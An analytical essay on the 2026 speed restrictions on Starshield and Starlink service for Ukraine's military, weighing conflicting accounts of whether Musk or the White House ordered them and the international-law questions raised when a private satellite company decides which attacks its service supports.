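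A Reuters investigation, which Defense News reprinted on 16 October, supported Musk. Two US officials and a Western official said that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Starshield for Ukraine's military needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. They did not say who in the White House had made the decision or who had carried it out. The Straits Times' version of the story, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), includes a senior Ukrainian official's statement that Americans had told Kyiv the same thing, and a senior US official's denial: "No such request was ever made by the president."

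Four days later, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing sources, that Musk himself had ordered the slowdown. He and Trump had both been angry about the refinery strikes, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Ordered Ukraine Starlink Slowdown* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gives a similar account from people familiar with the matter.

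The Journal's sources disagreed about Trump's part, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). Some officials said Musk had acted alone, while another source said he had spoken to several senior officials, including Trump, before imposing the limits. As the uproar grew, SpaceX approached the White House to agree on a statement that the two had coordinated. Meduza also relays a Telegraph report, citing four sources, that Musk had taken the idea of a slowdown to Trump. One of those sources said Trump agreed.

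Officials on the record denied giving any order, though not in quite the same way:

- Trump said that he had not made the decision and did not know who had, but also that nobody should blame Musk.
- Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026).
- Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said Washington had ordered nothing and changed nothing, and that the provider may make such decisions under its terms of service. Carter (2026), in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute*, reported his remarks.
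- Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said on 17 October that the Ukrainian terminals did not at that time have access to the military package at all, according to h.ua's *Обмеження Starshield і Starlink для України* (2026). On 21 October he said that a private commercial contract governs the service and the speeds SpaceX can offer, as Ramos (2026), in *Rubio States Starlink Access in Ukraine is Musk's Decision*, reported. Any earlier talks between Musk and the White House, he added, would be "irrelevant".

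The account that fits most of this evidence is that Musk proposed the cap and Trump, or someone close to him, agreed to it. Reuters' sources would then have seen a message come from the White House, while the Journal's and CBS's sources would have known whose idea it was. Trump could truthfully deny *requesting* anything if he only agreed. Vance's hint would also make sense under this account.

The account is still a reconstruction from anonymous sources with reasons to shift the blame. Three weeks before an election, officials had an obvious motive to say that Musk acted alone. SpaceX's request for a joint statement is ambiguous, because the company might have wanted the White House to admit that SpaceX was acting on orders, or it might have wanted protection from criticism for a decision it made alone.

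Rubio's suggestion that the government has no say is the least convincing part of the official case. On 23 October Reuters reported that the Biden and Trump administrations had both asked SpaceX several times to switch Starlink on or off in various places, according to Raw Story's *Bombshell report guts Marco Rubio’s claim White House ‘cannot direct’ Musk* (2026). A request is weaker than an order because SpaceX can refuse it. But Trump could also have asked the company to lift a speed cap, and he could have done so publicly on 14 October.

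Hegseth's position has the larger consequence for the contracts, because if he was right, the Pentagon bought a military service for Ukraine that SpaceX may slow down in the middle of a war, and the decision never left Musk. If Musk was right, the contracts moved the decision to Washington, which used it against Ukraine. If Musk proposed the cap and Trump agreed, Musk no longer made the final decision but still had a great deal of influence over it. Ukraine had no say in any of these cases, because the contract Himes described is between SpaceX and the US government.

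On 24 October, Musk said he had closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use Starlink for lethal attacks. He was talking about the commercial service and continued to deny responsibility for the limits on Starshield, though some readers took his statement for a confession.

### The cap comes back

Ukraine's new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, announced on the same day that full service had returned. The ministry was seeing stable connections on objects moving faster than 400 km/h. Khmara credited "direct dialogue" and Zelensky's diplomacy with Washington, whereas Fedorov had thanked Musk ten days earlier. The Ukrainians evidently did not know whether they needed to persuade Musk or Washington, so they tried both.

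The relief lasted less than three weeks. *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that on 12 November Ukraine said links were again failing above 161 km/h. A Ukrainian official said that by the third day every Starshield mission was failing, and senior officials told the Financial Times they saw the cap as pressure during peace talks. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) reports SpaceX's reply that there had "been no change". Zelensky said the company had blamed any trouble on a technical issue, and that he did not believe that explanation.

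The figure of 100 percent probably overstates the damage, at least as a lasting effect. Two weeks later, military sources described very heavy drone losses on some missions and the cancellation of others, which implies that some drones were getting through. One of them, a senior member of Ukraine's military, said the cap existed only over Ukrainian territory that Russia occupies. Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, reported this on 27 November, a day after the BBC published an interview in which Zelensky confirmed that restrictions remained in place there.

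A malfunction probably wouldn't follow the front line, so someone had apparently combined a speed cap with a geofence. This would let interceptors fly fast over Ukrainian-held cities while slowing strike drones on their way to Russian depots, radars and launch sites. That is close to the "defensive" use Musk says he allows on commercial Starlink, but it would also suit a White House that wanted leverage over Kyiv without being blamed for civilian deaths. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the restriction was deliberate, but it does little to show who chose it.

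The cap did little to protect the refineries, which are in Russia, because the missions that Ukrainians reported losing were mostly over occupied Ukraine. If anger about attacks on refineries led to the cap, its purpose was to penalize Ukraine for them.

### Inspectors, senators and the budget

On 15 October nine senators, led by Democrat Jeanne Shaheen and Republican Thom Tillis, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. They were worried about Americans as well as Ukrainians, because US diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv had reportedly struggled to reach their shelters during air raids while the restrictions were in force. The inspector general declined, though that office was best placed to compare the Pentagon's contract with its orders.

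On 23 October, House members from Silicon Valley wrote to Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, to demand a government-wide investigation. They argued that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions independently or the president had restricted an ally's communications, and that both possibilities were alarming. The letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), leaves out the possibility that Musk and Trump acted together. By 12 November, 105 lawmakers were calling on the administration and SpaceX for an explanation and full restoration of service, according to UNN's *Конгресс США требует от администрации Трампа и SpaceX объяснений из-за ограничений Starshield* (2026).

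The next day, Shaheen and her fellow Democrat Chris Coons made the most precise demand, in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). They told Musk to preserve every relevant record since 1 September, including contracts, network logs, configuration changes and messages on private phones, and to confirm by 30 November that he had done so. They also wanted to know by then who had approved each restriction and under what authority.

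Those records could probably settle the matter. A configuration log would show when the cap began and which employee entered it, and related messages might show who asked for it. But the records can be preserved without being handed over, and two senators in the minority cannot issue a subpoena by themselves.

Himes should have more leverage from January 2027, when he is due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. His letter of 20 November complained that SpaceX had given his staff no substantive answer to repeated requests for a briefing, and warned that he would find it difficult to keep supporting money for the government-owned systems the company is developing. *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers* (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he made the same threat to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Elon Musk's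 SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) describes one possible method, "ring fencing", in which the annual intelligence bill blocks money for a project until the contractor or agency meets set conditions.

The threat applies to future satellites, so carrying it out would not cut off Ukraine. It might not influence Musk much either, because American intelligence agencies want those satellites and few other companies can build and launch so many. A freeze would hurt the agencies as well as SpaceX. Himes would also need votes from colleagues who may not share his view. Congress had imposed no restriction when he wrote, and as of early December SpaceX is not known to have answered the senators' questions.

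## Should a private company decide which attacks its service supports?

Musk said that enabling coverage near Crimea would have made SpaceX "complicit in a major act of war". In law, complicity means helping someone commit a wrong. Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion, and enemy warships are lawful targets, so helping to attack them would not have been complicity in that sense. But helping in a war may make the helper's government a party to the conflict, and the helper's staff and equipment may lose their protection from attack. Each consequence has its own legal test, and some of these tests depend heavily on whether a company sells internet service to a whole country or switches on coverage for one known attack.

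### Does the United States answer for SpaceX?

A state is not normally responsible for what its private companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, listed the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and two of them might fit SpaceX. Article 8 covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and Article 11 covers conduct that it adopts as its own. Gerałt (2024), in *Starlink’s Provision of Telecommunication Services During the Time of Armed Conflict*, considered both and found no public evidence that either applied.

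Activities in space come under a stricter rule. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private firms out of space, and the United States, which had not. In the Lieber Institute's *The Risk of Commercial Actors in Outer Space* (2022), Tara Brown of the US Naval War College concludes that Starlink's service to Ukraine is attributable to the United States because SpaceX could not operate without American authorisation. Gerałt reads Article VI more narrowly, as a way of making states comply with the treaty itself.

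Even on Brown's reading, the United States is responsible only if the service breaches an obligation, most likely neutrality. Under a 1907 Hague Convention, a neutral state need not stop private firms from exporting arms to a country at war, or stop that country from using privately owned telegraph and telephone equipment. Brown extends the telegraph exemption to satellite internet. Goines, Biller and Grunert, three scholars with US Air Force ties, were less sure in the Lieber Institute's *The Russia-Ukraine War and the Space Domain* (2022). They noted that the exemption requires equal treatment of both sides, which sanctions on Russia probably ruled out, and that Article VI might turn a private export into a public one.

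Their doubt is reasonable, but resolving it would change little. According to the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. If that view is wrong, the United States had already breached neutrality far more plainly by sending Ukraine weapons.

### Would coverage have made the United States a party?

SpaceX could not have become a party to this war. Only states, international organisations and certain national liberation movements can be parties to a conflict between states, according to Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*. Ray and Selvamurthy (2023), in *Starlink’s Role in Ukraine*, claim that Starlink became a party by guiding Ukrainian drones, but this rule excludes companies.

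The United States could become a party to the war, but a breach of neutrality alone would not make it one. Wentker and colleagues require a direct connection to the hostilities and some coordination with the state being helped. Wentker adds, in the Lieber Institute's *Joining in Wars* (2024), that the helper must know the facts that establish both. Joint air strikes meet this test, but a general supply of weapons does not, because only the later use of the weapons harms the enemy. Routine intelligence-sharing also falls short, though locating a specific target for an attack may be enough.

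Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, proposed four factors in the Lieber Institute's *Are We at War?* (2022): whether the state intends to contribute to a specific operation, how much its help benefits that operation, how integral the help is, and how soon the recipient uses it. General Starlink service scores low on nearly all of them. SpaceX supplied hospitals, ministries and army units alike, month after month, usually without knowing which messages supported which attacks.

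A government that switched on coverage in response to the Sevastopol request would probably have become a party to the war on Schmitt's test. It would have known the target and the purpose. The boats were already at sea and would have used the connection at once, and their operators could not steer them to the ships without it. But Schmitt concedes that states have not agreed on a threshold, and some authorities set it higher. *Co-belligerency*, a paper from the French defence ministry's research institute, IRSEM, says that arming another state's forces or giving them intelligence is not enough.

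But SpaceX would have been the one switching on the coverage, and the US government had made no decision to help with this attack. IRSEM notes that a state does not become a party because its nationals take part in hostilities in a personal capacity. Brown argues that Article VI does not make the US a party either, because it determines who is responsible for a wrongful act and has no bearing on who is at war. Just Security's *The Outer Space Treaty and Promoting Responsible Use of Space* disagrees, calling the risk "more than theoretical" because liability for Starlink's actions may fall on the US. Brown has the better argument, because international judges have used different tests to decide who is responsible and who is at war, and a state can owe compensation for a company's conduct without having taken part in the fighting.

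Musk later said he would have acted on a presidential directive. That seems odd, because a directive would have supplied the official decision that was missing, and so would have brought the United States closer to being a party to the war than if Musk had agreed on his own.

The legal consequences would have been less severe than the phrase "act of war" suggests. Becoming a party to a conflict is not in itself unlawful, and Wentker points out that it does not in itself entitle the other side to use force. But if the United States became a party, the law of war would no longer protect its forces from attack.

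### Could SpaceX's engineers lose their protection?

Civilians may not be attacked "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, has set three criteria for direct participation, and an act must meet all of them. Suppose an engineer had opened coverage off Crimea that night:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects. Helping explosive boats reach a warship clearly meets this.
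- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part. Opening coverage for one raid probably meets this, though a defender could reply that the operator and the explosive do the damage and the engineer only supplies a utility.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The act must be specifically designed to help one side and harm the other. An engineer who knew what the coverage was for would probably meet this. One who was told only to change a setting on a map would not.

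An engineer who maintains the network for everyone does not meet the ICRC's causation test, because that work only builds or preserves Ukraine's general capacity to fight. Ukraine's dependence on the network doesn't change this. Schmitt would give more weight to how critical an activity is, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026). That would expose more technicians to attack. The ICRC's narrower rule is safer, since almost any specialist at an important supplier can be described as critical.

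The engineer would also have lost protection only while participating, which here might mean minutes at a keyboard. Russia would need a separate justification for attacking someone in the United States, because that would be a use of force against the United States.

Governments do not always respect these limits. Völkerrechtsblog recounts that on 31 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards named 18 American technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included Tesla, Musk's car company. Iranian drones had already struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. So a company has reason to worry about its staff even when the law protects them.

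### Are the satellites and terminals lawful targets?

An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Such an object is not protected just because civilians own it or also use it.

Starlink already met the first test by September 2022 because Ukrainian commanders and artillery crews relied on it, so refusing the Sevastopol request did not keep the satellites civilian. Providing coverage for the attack would have given Russia one more example of military use, but the general service had already exposed the network.

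The second test is harder for Russia to meet. In the Lieber Institute's *Can Starlink Satellites Be Lawfully Targeted?*, Brown argues that destroying one satellite would hardly disrupt the service, so a definite advantage is hard to see. Destroying enough satellites to disrupt it would bring an advantage but create an enormous amount of debris. China's destruction of a single weather satellite in 2007 produced about 35,000 pieces, some of which NASA expected to stay in orbit for about 40 years. Brown concludes that the constellation is a valid military objective but that physically attacking all of it would almost certainly be unlawful. That conclusion looks stronger now that the constellation is about five times larger.

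Jamming avoids the debris, and so does attacking terminals on the ground. Staffeldt (2023) argues that a terminal normally used at home loses its protection once it is given to the military and is near a base or the fighting. A terminal bolted to an explosive boat clearly loses protection, since it is part of the weapon.

Breaking Defense reported that Dmitry Rogozin, then head of Russia's space agency, suggested in the first weeks of the invasion that Starlink might no longer be "purely civilian" and later called SpaceX an "arm" of the Pentagon. In September 2022, the same month as the Sevastopol request, Russia told a UN working group that using commercial satellites for military purposes was "indirect participation in armed conflicts" and that "quasi-civil infrastructure" may be a legitimate target for retaliation. At a later UN meeting, Russian and Iranian delegates accused Starlink of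 breaching international law, according to Litnarovych in *Russia and Iran Accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of Violating International Law*.

The phrase "indirect participation" undercuts Russia's case, because civilians lose their protection only by participating directly. The word "retaliation" also weakens it, since an object is a lawful target because of its military use, not because of a grievance against its owner. Just Security noted that Russia also argued in 2023 that the law of war does not apply to military operations in space. If that were so, Russia could not rely on that law to call a satellite a legitimate target.

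These statements are still evidence of what Russia might do, and a company can take a threat seriously even if it considers the threat unlawful. Gerałt goes too far in calling the idea that one company's service could amount to major escalation "far-fetched at best and narcissistic at worst". Gerałt shows that the service probably broke no law, but whether Russia would escalate depended on its leaders, who had already started an unlawful war.

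### The company's right to refuse

Melissa de Zwart, a space lawyer, defends the refusal in Cosmos' *Elon Musk’s satellites buck convention* as "the sort of commercial decision that anyone is entitled to make". No treaty obliges a company to provide coverage for a foreign military's attack. SpaceX's engineers had not enlisted, and their government had not ordered the operation. The legal tests for direct participation in hostilities strengthen this argument, because agreeing to the request would have brought the staff closer to meeting them than their ordinary work did.

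The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services, The Record reported. Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, says in Just Security's *Digital Tech Companies in War* that companies wanting to keep their protection must stop staff from participating directly in hostilities. He also suggests separating military from civilian services where feasible. Starshield partly separates the two, but it runs on the same satellites as the civilian service, so an attack on them would still affect civilians.

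Musk's refusal was more than an ordinary commercial decision because Ukraine couldn't go to another provider. Only his company could have steered the boats to Sevastopol, so the refusal stopped the attack. *What Iran’s Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine’s Drone War Reveal* (2026) argues that when SpaceX cuts access to prevent hostile use, it exercises a power traditionally reserved to governments, without the transparency or legal limits that governments face. Voters can't remove Musk, and Ukraine had no body it could appeal to.

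A company could reduce this problem by publishing general rules and applying them to every customer. If SpaceX had announced a ban on terminals aboard weapons in advance, Ukraine could have planned around it. SpaceX would also not have had to judge individual attacks, which is the kind of involvement that brings a supplier closest to the hostilities. The ban would still have hurt Ukraine more than Russia, because Ukraine was relying on improvised boats that needed Starlink, while Russia had cruise missiles that did not. But because the rule would have been public, Ukraine and its allies could have contested it before any boat was launched.

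A company's right to refuse is strongest when a customer asks for something new, as Musk says Ukraine did at Sevastopol, and weakest when the company withdraws a service already in use, as SpaceX reportedly did at Kherson.

### A decision for the supplier's government

If supporting an attack can draw a country into a war, its elected government has a better claim to decide than a company's owner. The Scottish Council on Global Affairs (2024) warned that a company serving a foreign military without its home state's knowledge and authorisation could undermine that state's foreign policy or draw it into direct conflict. A refusal can also undermine foreign policy. In September 2022, Washington was arming Ukraine while an American company was withholding the connection for a Ukrainian attack.

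The US government has the means to take charge of such decisions. Article VI already obliges it to supervise SpaceX, and it can set terms when it buys the service. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to give priority to defence orders, and it counts military assistance to foreign nations as national defence. Nobody has tested whether the act could force a company to open coverage for a particular attack. *Should Elon Musk Decide Who Wins Wars?*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, calls the current regulation of satellite internet a "hodgepodge" and argues for reform.

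The dispute over the October 2026 restrictions shows that a government can use the Starlink connection to put pressure on an ally and, if it works through a company, deny having done so.

International law gives Ukraine little help against such pressure. Santos (2026) points out in *Starshield Ukraine* that Article VI does not guarantee uninterrupted access to military satellite services. The annex to the 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine expressly creates no legal rights or obligations. So even if the White House ordered the speed cap, Ukraine would struggle to name an obligation that the order breached.

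Congress could address the secrecy more easily than the political motive. It could require any restriction on an ally's wartime service to be a written order from a named official, with a copy to the relevant committees and, except in an emergency, notice to the ally. A president could still restrict service to weaken Ukraine's position in peace talks but would be answerable for the decision, and that accountability is the main reason to have a government decide rather than a company.

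An order to restrict service is also legally safer for Washington than an order to enable a particular attack. A government that approved Ukrainian strikes one at a time would take part in them much more directly than one that supplied a connection and let Kyiv choose the targets. If the United States wants to help Ukraine without becoming a party to the war, it has a legal reason to set general terms and not change them for individual strikes.

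### Alternatives under the user's control

In November 2026, European governments saw the restrictions as a threat to their own defence. Danish Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said Washington knew that Ukraine and other European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without these satellites, according to Cook (2026), in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*. A European Commission spokesperson called the reports "deeply concerning" and, if confirmed, "unacceptable". Two days earlier, EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius had warned that Starlink could lose trust if it broke contracts that European countries pay for, according to Vivdych (2026), in *EU defense commissioner*.

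Ukraine's government would face neither Musk's judgement nor Trump's if it controlled its own network, or could at least switch between suppliers. The difficulty is building one in time. The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) found in October that Europe had no ready-made replacement, and none of the European options is close to one:

- OneWeb, a network owned by the European company Eutelsat, is already in orbit. Experts told the newspaper that it is not suited to frontline use and that Ukraine would have to replace its terminals.
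- GOVSATCOM, an EU scheme for sharing governments' satellite capacity, should be open to Ukraine from 2027, but Kubilius rates it below the system the EU is planning.
- IRIS², that planned system, is to have 348 satellites, including 66 added for defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's IRIS² Starlink rival moves to deployment*. The first launches are due from 2029, as Абрамович, in *ЄС будує альтернативу Starlink*, reported.

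A European network would not need to carry all of Ukraine's traffic, only the connections that SpaceX or Washington is most likely to cut, such as video from strike drones. The gap is therefore smaller for this purpose than the number of satellites implies, although Starlink has more than thirty times as many as IRIS² is meant to have. Signal delay need not be an obstacle either. OneWeb's satellites orbit at about 1,200 km, so a signal and its reply spend about 16 milliseconds travelling, which is short enough for steering a drone. It would be harder to supply terminals that are small, sturdy and cheap enough to lose in large numbers.

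Militaries are rushing to find alternatives to Starlink rather than waiting for 2029, as Tucker and Lawrence (2026) describe in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. Several European governments want national systems, which would give each full control but divide the money and engineers. Kubilius has urged them not to scatter their efforts. A shared system would be cheaper for each country, but Ukraine, which is outside the EU, would still depend on other governments to keep it connected.

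The EU is also trying to weaken Starlink's market dominance by restricting its access, backing competitors and writing new rules, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *EU moves to curb Elon Musk’s Starlink dominance with five-pronged strategy* (2026) reported. The US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, warned that European businesses could suffer "devastating" losses if Brussels shut out American companies. SpaceX warned that the plans could degrade Starlink's service in Ukraine, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. warns of “devastating” fallout if Europe blocks Starlink* (2026). Both warnings serve American interests, but the risk to Ukraine is real while it has no alternative to Starlink. Europe would do better to have alternative terminals working on Ukrainian drones before it restricts the network they use now.
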